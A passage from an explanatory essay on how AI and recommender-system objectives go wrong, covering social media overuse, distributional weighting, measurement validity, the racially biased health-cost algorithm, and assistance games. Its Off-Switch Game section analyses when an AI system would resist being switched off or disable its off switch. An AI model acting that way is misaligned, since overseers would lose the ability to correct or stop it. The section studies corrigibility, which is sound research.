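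Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, without self-control problems, use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than double the measured effect of the limits because the model lets habits build up over time. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The participants had volunteered through online advertisements during the first months of the pandemic. Self-control problems explained less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

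*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users. It also cites estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States. On these figures, most of the benefit would remain after subtracting the loss from overuse. But according to Bursztyn and colleagues, research on social media has usually held other people's use fixed or assumed that non-users are unaffected. Such estimates may be much too high for a platform that people join mainly to avoid being left out.

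Those who were paid to cut down scored only slightly higher on an index of well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly.

### Whose dollars count

W gives a dollar the same weight no matter who would pay it. Suppose an AI company can build either a feature worth $100 a year to a lawyer who earns $100,000 or one worth $20 a year to a cleaner who earns $10,000. Measured in dollars, the lawyer's feature is five times as valuable.

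Now suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each extra 1% of income does a person the same amount of good. Then the gains are

lawyer: ln(100,100) − ln(100,000) ≈ 0.001

cleaner: ln(10,020) − ln(10,000) ≈ 0.002.

The cleaner's feature now does twice as much good, because a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that the same effect on a person's life is measured as fewer dollars when that person is poorer.

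Economists use a more general assumption, that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/yᵉ, where y is income and e measures how quickly the value falls as income rises. The logarithm corresponds to e = 1. *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, a review that combines earlier estimates, tentatively recommends using 1.6 and testing 1.2 and 2.0 as lower and upper values. A dollar is worth about 40 times as much to the cleaner as to the lawyer at 1.6, and about 16 times as much at 1.2. The choice doesn't affect the ranking here, because the cleaner's feature wins whenever a dollar is worth more than five times as much to him as to her. If she earned only twice as much as he did, a dollar would be worth about three times as much to him at 1.6, and her feature would win.

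Governments face this problem when they compare the costs and benefits of a policy. Fleurbaey and Hammitt, in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, suggest that adding up unweighted willingness to pay may finally be falling into disrepute because it favours the wealthy. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, use the term "utility-weights" for weights meant to correct that bias. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* cautions that there is no easy answer to what the weights should be. Some economists would leave the dollars unweighted and help poorer people through taxes and benefits, because they think this is cheaper than designing every project to favour them, but their argument depends on governments actually redistributing.

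A company's accounts contain no such weights, and neither does the GDPval benchmark. GDPval values tasks by wages, so an hour saved for a lawyer counts for more than an hour saved for a nurse. The distortion may be smaller than expected for chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that higher income was only weakly associated with how much people valued chatbots, perhaps partly because the study asked how much money users would accept to give them up, not how much they could afford to pay for them.

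### Things that some people would not price

Imagine that a feed hides posts by members of an unpopular religious minority. Other users like the feed better and profit rises by $3 million, while the minority lose something they would have paid $1 million to keep. W goes up by $2 million. Many people would say that members of the minority have a right to equal treatment, and that a gain in W cannot justify violating it. Raising the $1 million figure would not satisfy them, because they think the strength of the right does not depend on what its holders could pay.

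In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways. It makes sense to value a tool for its use, but people call for respect, and treating them as things to buy and sell is the wrong way to value them. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel objects to markets in certain goods because poor people may sell when they have little choice, and because putting a price on something can corrupt it. He discusses Israeli nurseries that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a fee for a service.

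A company could treat rights as limits, ruling out any design that violates one and then choosing among the rest by W or by profit. This works for a clear case such as the hidden posts, but a platform with a fixed budget for removing threats and harassment still has to decide how many it will miss, even if it refuses to assign a monetary value to safety.

### Taxes, liability and regulation

An economist can accept most of this and still want companies to maximise profit. The British economist Arthur Pigou argued a century ago that the state can use a tax to correct a difference between private and social costs. Friedman likewise left the control of pollution mainly to government.

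Suppose the government taxes each feed by the harm it does to third parties. Feed A now earns 10 − 8 = 2 and feed B earns 8 − 2 = 6, so the company switches to B, even if nobody who works there cares about outsiders. The payment itself doesn't reduce W, because the government receives what the company pays. The government does not have to measure the harm exactly, either. If the tax covers a fraction t of it, B is the more profitable feed when

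8 − 2t > 10 − 8t,

that is, when t is greater than 1/3. An official who detects only half the harm from each feed will still set a tax that works. But she does have to know that A does more harm than B. If she can't tell them apart and taxes every feed 5, they earn 5 and 3, and the company stays with A.

This tax also doesn't reward the company for benefits it can't capture. Suppose feed C has a profit of 11, a consumer surplus of 1 and an external harm of 2, so that W is 10. After the tax, the company earns 9 from C and 6 from B, so it would choose C over B, although B's W is 13. For the company to build B, either users would have to be able to leave for a rival that treats them better, or the government would have to subsidise what they gain from B.

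Liability works through the courts. In March 2026, as Allcott and colleagues report, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first to reach trial of thousands pending about social media addiction. With liability, nobody has to estimate the harm in advance. But if only one victim in ten sues and wins, and the court awards only her own loss, the company expects to pay a tenth of the harm. Feed A would then earn 9.2 and feed B 7.8, so the company would keep A. Liability suits injuries that a particular person can trace to a particular product, so it is of little use against polarisation, where no single citizen could prove what she had lost.

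Governments can also restrict a product directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act forbids platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to under-18s without parental consent, and Australia went further in 2024 by banning major platforms for children under 16. Legislators can write such rules without putting a dollar figure on the harm, but they have to know which features cause it, which Allcott and colleagues consider a key challenge. Some features keep people on an app because they enjoy it and would choose more of it in advance, while others keep them there even though they would have preferred, in advance, not to have the feature. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a regulator with only usage figures could not tell them apart, and a tax on hours would fall on both.

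Separating them requires finding out what users would choose beforehand, for example by letting a random group switch off autoplay for the following week and counting how many do. Platforms already have the users and data for such tests, so Allcott and colleagues want independent researchers to have access to platform data, with protection for users' privacy.

A time limit that users set for themselves can help with regret, but it doesn't free them from a trap, because a student who leaves alone still misses out. Competition doesn't solve this either, because a rival platform that became equally popular would put the same pressure on her. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting features that make people afraid of being left out, even in competitive markets.

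Goodhart's law also applies to a regulator's measures. A tax on user complaints would give a company a reason to hide the complaint form. Taxes, liability and rules work best when the harm differs visibly between designs, the company can't easily change the measurement without changing the harm, and someone outside the company can check.

### What better accounting could settle

Better data would close some of these gaps almost completely. For others it would leave a disagreement about values.

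| Gap | What data could show | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits the company can't capture | What users would accept to give up the product | Little, if the offers are real |
| Effects on outsiders | Who gains or loses, and how much | How to value effects such as a more divided electorate |
| Use because others use | What people would pay for everyone to leave | Whether a majority may take the product from those who enjoy it |
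| Regret | What people choose in advance and in the moment | Which of the two choices counts |
| Unequal incomes | How fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises | Whether fairness requires extra weight for the poor |
| Rights | Whom a design affects, and how | Whether any gain could justify violating them |

Regret is hard to classify. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues treat the choice people make in advance as the better guide, which seems right for a woman who pays for an app to keep her off her phone at night. But people also sometimes plan to go to bed early, stay up talking to a friend and are glad they did. Measuring these choices cannot establish which one a feed should serve.

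Some users may want to keep a product even when it is a trap. In the TikTok experiment, 40% of users would not have paid anything for everyone to leave, and some of them presumably enjoy the app a great deal. W is calculated by adding up the sums of money on each side. Someone who thinks adults have a right to use a harmless app that their neighbours dislike will reject that method, however accurate the sums are.

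## The case for better measures

Some researchers think that most bad success metrics are measurement errors, which developers can find and fix with methods that social scientists already use. By this account, a feed that maximises clicks goes wrong because its developers assumed that clicks measure what users value and never checked that assumption. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue more narrowly in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms documented in research on algorithmic fairness result directly from a mismatch between the concept developers meant to measure and the way they measured it.

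### Stating and testing assumptions

Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to name the construct they want to measure, state the assumptions that link it to the data, and test those assumptions before using the results. Even measuring a person's height involves assumptions about, for example, whether shoes count. If a ruler reads too high as often as too low, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not remove this error, so the averages would exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

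An untested assumption in a measure can cost people money. The British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages she received in a one-month window. Someone who received her £1,000 salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits she needed. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught this by starting the window on different dates and checking whether the calculated income stayed the same. That would have tested the measure's reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree when what they measure has not changed.

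A reliable measure can still capture the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of construct validity. Several examples below come from value-added models, which many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in their students' test results.

| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
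| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, so it ranks a rich artist with low earnings too low in socioeconomic status |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct instead? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
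| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Taller people tend to weigh more, so measured height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers believe about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families have low incomes and good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Districts used the scores in decisions about teachers' jobs, which encouraged teaching to the test |

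Validity is a matter of degree, and passing one check can make a measure seem more valid than it is. For example, a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime may count arrests as crimes. It would probably agree with other scores that do the same, but all of them would miss crimes that lead to no arrest and include false arrests.

Computer scientists mostly test a model by how well it predicts data it was not trained on. This test cannot expose a bad proxy, because the new data contain the same proxy. Researchers have since applied the framework to problems other than fairness, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade the output of other systems.

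### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these algorithms screen about 200 million people a year.

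Measuring benefit directly would mean estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Developers avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Many then assume that a patient's medical costs reflect her needs. They can then simply train an algorithm to predict next year's costs from this year's insurance claims, which makes future cost the label, or the quantity to be predicted.

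Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its scores, the data behind them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

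The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness, which the programme was meant to manage. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

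The two findings are compatible because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs, but a Black patient costs $2,000 less than an equally ill White patient. A White patient with three conditions then costs $6,000, and so does a Black patient with four. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly gives them the same score. In general, if each condition adds k dollars and the spending gap is g dollars, a Black patient needs g/k more conditions than a White patient to get the same score. Predicting cost more accurately does not shrink that difference.

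The actual gap between patients with the same number of chronic conditions averaged $1,801 a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research finding that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

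### Changing the label

To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at that threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are often quoted, but the increase comes from the simulated replacement, not from a new algorithm.

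The researchers also trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows who each algorithm placed in the top 3%, and what share of the whole population's costs and illness that group accounted for.

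| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while an algorithm has to predict them. All three algorithms predicted each outcome reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might have thought the choice of label did not matter.

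Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested an index combining predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They concluded that such biases "are fixable", although the manufacturer had not yet put the improved version into use when they published.

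This is good evidence that developers can find and reduce a large measurement error without inventing a new kind of algorithm. But the new label counts chronic conditions only if someone has diagnosed them, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than she is. The experiments also didn't test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares labels using a metric based on how readily a model learns about each group. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed significantly by race whichever label was used.

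Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that the same forces operate in other important social sectors and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, researchers often assume that a proxy differs from the true label only by random noise. This assumption may be one reason the bias goes unnoticed, because errors that fall mainly on one group do not cancel out across many patients as random errors tend to.

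As a first step towards a remedy, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers ask whether the thing they predict is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers who answered quickly might have accepted cost, since one aim of the programmes was to save money and an actuaries' review of ten leading algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Comparing the scores with patients' illnesses revealed the problem.

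### Inferring value from behaviour

Developers of a feed have no medical records to check against, and usually combine clicks, replies and other signals using weights they choose themselves. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, instead estimated from data how much each behaviour reveals about value. They tried the method on three days of Twitter notifications to millions of users, such as an alert that several people had liked a post.

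"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no fact. Connecting that fact to the data requires an anchor, which is one behaviour whose meaning is assumed. The paper uses the "See less often" button as its anchor and assumes that users never press it on a notification they value.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an anchor works. Suppose users press the button on 10% of unwanted notifications. If they press it on 6% of the notifications they open, then 6/10 of those must be unwanted, so there is a 40% chance that a user values a notification she opens. But people often open something to find out whether they like it, so they may press the button more readily after opening. If they press it on 20% of the unwanted notifications they open, only 6/20 of opened notifications are unwanted, and the chance that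 a user values one is 70%.

The Twitter model needed this correction. It started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification. Before the researchers accounted for users clicking to judge whether a notification was valuable, a click appeared to lower that chance to 32%. After the correction, a click raised it to 65%, watching a video to 77% and replying to 93%. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen (91%), but not if she was already in the app (64%).

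These percentages depend on bold assumptions. To estimate how people behave towards notifications they value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose. They call this method rough, because an algorithm tuned for clicks can increase clicks without increasing value.

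The anchor also affects what the model counts as value. Milli and colleagues point out that people reply in anger and watch addictive videos out of temptation. If they never press "See less often", the model may count their behaviour as approval. The researchers tested only whether the estimates fitted together as expected, for example whether a favourite was better evidence of value than a click. They recommend comparing the estimates with survey answers, studying why people press each button, and watching whether more users complain or quit once the measure guides recommendations.

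### Well-being metrics in products

Companies can also ask people directly about their well-being. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, which Facebook and Google help to fund, proposes borrowing measures of well-being from psychology and public policy. Many such surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. The answers vary little with passing moods, but life satisfaction has many causes besides a feed, so a product team needs a narrower proxy that its own decisions can affect.

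Facebook tried something similar in its 2018 changes to the News Feed. For years, it had asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen. It used answers like these to train a model to predict "meaningful interactions", and ranked posts likely to produce them higher in the feed. A related change to video reduced time on Facebook by an estimated 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

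Facebook inferred the link between its measure and well-being from earlier research, in which active use of social media appeared better for people than passive scrolling. It published no evaluation of whether anyone's well-being improved. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the company named a construct and chose a measure, but the public never saw evidence that the measure was valid.

The Partnership on AI post suggests a fuller process, in which affected people help choose a well-being metric, and the company finds a proxy for it and judges the product team by that proxy. The team could then build the proxy into the objective function or improve the product's score on it in other ways, and would keep checking both the metric and the proxy for side effects. The process could also apply outside social media. For example, a company that assigns gig work could measure how much workers' incomes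 vary from week to week, and spread changes in demand among them.

### Welfare as a learning objective

A more ambitious proposal is to train systems on an explicit measure of how much people benefit. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define welfare as

welfare = average of w × u,

where u is what each person gains from the system's decisions and w is the weight given to that gain. A social planner chooses the weights, much as governments choose distributional weights for comparing costs and benefits. The planner could be a government or a company's own management.

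Ordinary accuracy is a special case of this formula in which u is 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one, and everyone has the same weight. A developer who maximises accuracy therefore assumes that everyone gains equally from a correct prediction. Suppose that 10 of 100 users would each gain 20 from a correct prediction and the other 90 would each gain 1. A model that is right for only those 90 has 90% accuracy and a total gain of 90. A model that is right for the 10 and for 70 of the others has only 80% accuracy but a total gain of 10 × 20 + 70 = 270.

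Putting this into practice requires knowing how much each person gains. Rosenfeld and Xu warn that users often have better information about this than the system does, and have reason to exaggerate if claiming larger gains gets them better predictions. People also compete for scarce resources. If a school trains a model to decide which pupils get help with an exam, the places could go to those best at appearing qualified. Rosenfeld and Xu recommend tools from economics, such as auctions and contracts, that can give people reasons to report honestly.

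Their position paper does not test a finished system. They acknowledge long-standing criticisms of welfare economics, including the difficulty of comparing one person's gain with another's and the need for a central planner. The formula makes a developer's assumptions visible but does not supply the numbers.

### Objections and replies

People could game a better measure too, even one close to the real goal. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (2023) describes research finding that when New York's health department published hospitals' death rates, hospitals had an incentive to choose healthier patients, and severely ill patients ended up with much worse outcomes. Similarly, if chronic conditions determined who got extra care, a clinic could record more diagnoses to get its patients that care.

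Measurement researchers accept this objection. Jacobs and Wallach judge a measure's validity partly by the effects of using it, so teaching to the test counts as evidence against the validity of test scores. The Partnership on AI post says that a metric may be useful only for a limited time and that the people running a system can replace the metric. Replacing it is a reasonable answer for a school or a feed whose managers check regularly, but offers less protection if a system can do serious harm by pursuing a flawed proxy before anyone notices.

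Surveys have their own problems. Facebook surveyed thousands of people, a small fraction of its users, and had to predict how the rest would have answered. People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and asking more people does not remove a shared tendency to misreport, as when people misreport their height on dating websites. Measurement researchers also accept these limits, but see them as reasons to study the errors and compare surveys with other evidence. For example, a company could interview some of the people who ignored its survey to see whether their answers differ.

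A deeper objection is that choosing a construct already involves a value judgement. Jacobs and Wallach agree, and give the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker replied that a high rating meant the same for both groups, because Black and White defendants who received one were equally likely to reoffend.

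Both statements can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The score rates 50 people in A and 20 in B as high risk, and 60% of those rated high risk in each group do reoffend. So 20 of the 50 people in A who will not reoffend are rated high risk (40%), compared with 8 of the 80 in B (10%). When the groups reoffend at different rates, a score like this cannot in general satisfy both ideas of fairness. More careful measurement can establish these percentages but cannot determine which idea the courts should adopt. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate that choice openly as a question of values, because putting it in mathematical terms hides it from the people it affects most.

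Milli and colleagues likewise leave the designer to decide what "value" should mean, and Rosenfeld and Xu leave the planner to choose the weights. The Partnership on AI post proposes giving affected people a say in the metric, but concedes that it is not obvious how a large platform could ask a billion users what to optimise for, or even how to frame the question.

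## The case for treating the objective as uncertain

Developers can test every proxy they use and still leave out something that matters. A feed's makers might carefully measure interest, variety and sleep, then discover that the feed has also changed how neighbours argue with each other. Some computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and several of his colleagues and students, conclude that no written objective will be complete. They want an AI system to treat its objective as evidence about what people want, and to revise its estimate as it gets more evidence.

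### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing an objective with writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party owes the other in every possible circumstance, and economists and lawyers accept that people can rarely if ever write one. For example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, and the agreement mentions neither hurricanes nor rotten peas. The farmer still does not mean to promise peas after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten ones.

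Most of the reasons why contracts have gaps apply to AI objectives too:

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In an AI objective |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties can't think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Cost | Drafting more terms takes time and money | So does engineering a fuller objective |
| Technical limits | A court could not verify whether someone had kept the term | Nobody knows how to train a system on the goal |
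| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | Designers expect to change the objective later |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

Contracts between people work even when they leave things out, because people fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would be ashamed of breaking the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid it.

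A general rule against disturbing things would not solve this. The robot should knock the vase over if it has to when the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that developers could build a community's norms into a system in advance, just as they doubt that anyone could write a complete contract. They conjecture that a robust solution will need systems that can consult outside norms when there is a gap in their objective, as the worker does.

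### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine who share a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the person wants. Both players receive the same reward. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities by observing what she does.

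The machine's goal is always to increase a person's reward, so it does not adopt her desires as its own. If she makes coffee every morning, the machine should learn that she wants coffee, not try to get coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the machine. In one of the paper's examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. Two paperclips are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than the 1 from one of each. But if she makes two paperclips and the machine assumes she is making what she likes best, it infers only that θ is above 0.5. If all values were equally likely at the start, its best guess is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 45.9 to her, less than the 50 she would get from 50 of each.

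If she makes one of each instead, the machine can infer that she is almost indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her own work is then worth 0.02 less to her, but the machine's is worth 4.1 more. This works only if the machine interprets her choice as a lesson. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, what the machine infers from one action depends on the person's whole way of acting, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The machine has a similar reason to ask questions, since a better estimate of θ lets it choose actions that are worth more to both of them.

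### Why an uncertain system accepts correction

An AI system with a fixed objective can have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can change this. In the game, a machine is considering an action worth U to a person, but only the person knows U. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

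Suppose the machine's estimate is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, she allows the action only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain from waiting compared with the next best option is 4. For a person who always decides correctly, the general formula is

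Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)},

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. If the machine is certain, Δ is zero, and any chance that she will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

People do make mistakes. Let p, at least 0.5, be the machine's probability that the action is good, and let q be the chance that she decides wrongly. Waiting is then worth 10(p − q) and acting at once 10(2p − 1), so the machine should wait when

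q < 1 − p.

The machine should defer to a person only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 60% confident defers to someone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% confident defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

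Developers cannot make a system safe by making it as uncertain as possible about its objective, because it would then be useless. *The Off-Switch Game* concludes that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The paper's model also assumes that the person is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

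### An assistant that builds houses

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan while it is still unsure of the goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that cut the computation exponentially and no longer required the person to be perfectly rational. But most experiments used tiny worlds with at most about ten possible goals.

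*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game based on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The assistant's neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

In tests with simulated players, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3%. Real players gave the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like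 them.

The experiment shows that the approach can work well beyond toy problems, but a house plan is an unusually definite goal. People who open a feed rarely have a plan for what they want to see. Laidlaw and colleagues also only sketch how developers might train a chatbot this way, without training one themselves. In their sketch, one language model would play a user with a hidden task and another would judge whether the assistant completed it.

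### What happens to whatever the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) calculate how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the objective she gives the machine includes only J of them, with J < L. Her utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits what is possible, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, b_i.

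Their first theorem concerns any continuous objective that rises with every attribute it mentions. If the machine optimises it and the world settles at a state s*, then

s*_k = b_k for every omitted attribute k.

The proof is by contradiction. If the machine had finished optimizing with an omitted attribute still above its floor, it could get a higher score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not have finished.

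Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum, U = A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the developers tell the system to maximise A + B.

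The table follows a feed with an invented starting point, high in diversity and well-being, along one path the system could take.

| State of the feed | A | B | C | D | Objective (A + B) | Utility (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 4 | 17.4 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Pushed further | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
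| Full optimisation, floors at zero | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete objective raises utility from 17.4 to 20. After that, the objective keeps improving while utility falls. The final step adds only 0.14 to the objective and lowers utility by 1.9. Because of the squares, each extra unit of revenue uses more of the budget than the last, while each further cut in diversity frees less. The system therefore sacrifices a lot of diversity and well-being for very little revenue.

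A higher floor prevents the worst of these trades. If C and D cannot fall below 3, full optimisation ends with a utility of 18.8, higher than at the start. With floors of 2, 1 and 0, utility ends at 17.6, 16 and 14.1. So a company that guaranteed a minimum of diversity and well-being would limit the damage even if its objective did not include them, provided it could tell when the feed reached the minimum.

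The second theorem states when the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any u, however low, any incomplete objective of the kind described above and any omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that full optimisation leaves utility at or below u whenever b_k < B. The theorem also runs the other way, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

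The condition fails if people can swap attributes at a constant rate. Suppose U = A + C and A + C can be at most 10. A system that maximises A will reduce C without limit, but each unit of C removed adds a unit of A, so U stays at 10. The loss grows only if each further unit of A requires giving up more C than the last.

The floor also has to be low enough. In the feed example, the system stops lowering well-being at zero because the square of a negative number is positive, so going below zero would use up budget instead of freeing more. With a different constraint, it would keep going. Suppose each attribute x uses up eˣ of a total budget of 4. The best state has every attribute at 0, and U is 0. If the system maximises A + B and the floors for C and D are −5, U ends at −8.6. With floors of −10, U ends at −18.6. A + B stays below 1.4 however low the floors are.

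The theorems describe a system that optimises a fixed objective completely. A real feed has competitors, and its engineers intervene, so the theorems do not predict how much harm it will do. But they undermine the assumption that a more powerful optimiser is always an improvement.

### Updating the objective

In the feed example, A + B was the right objective at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

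(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

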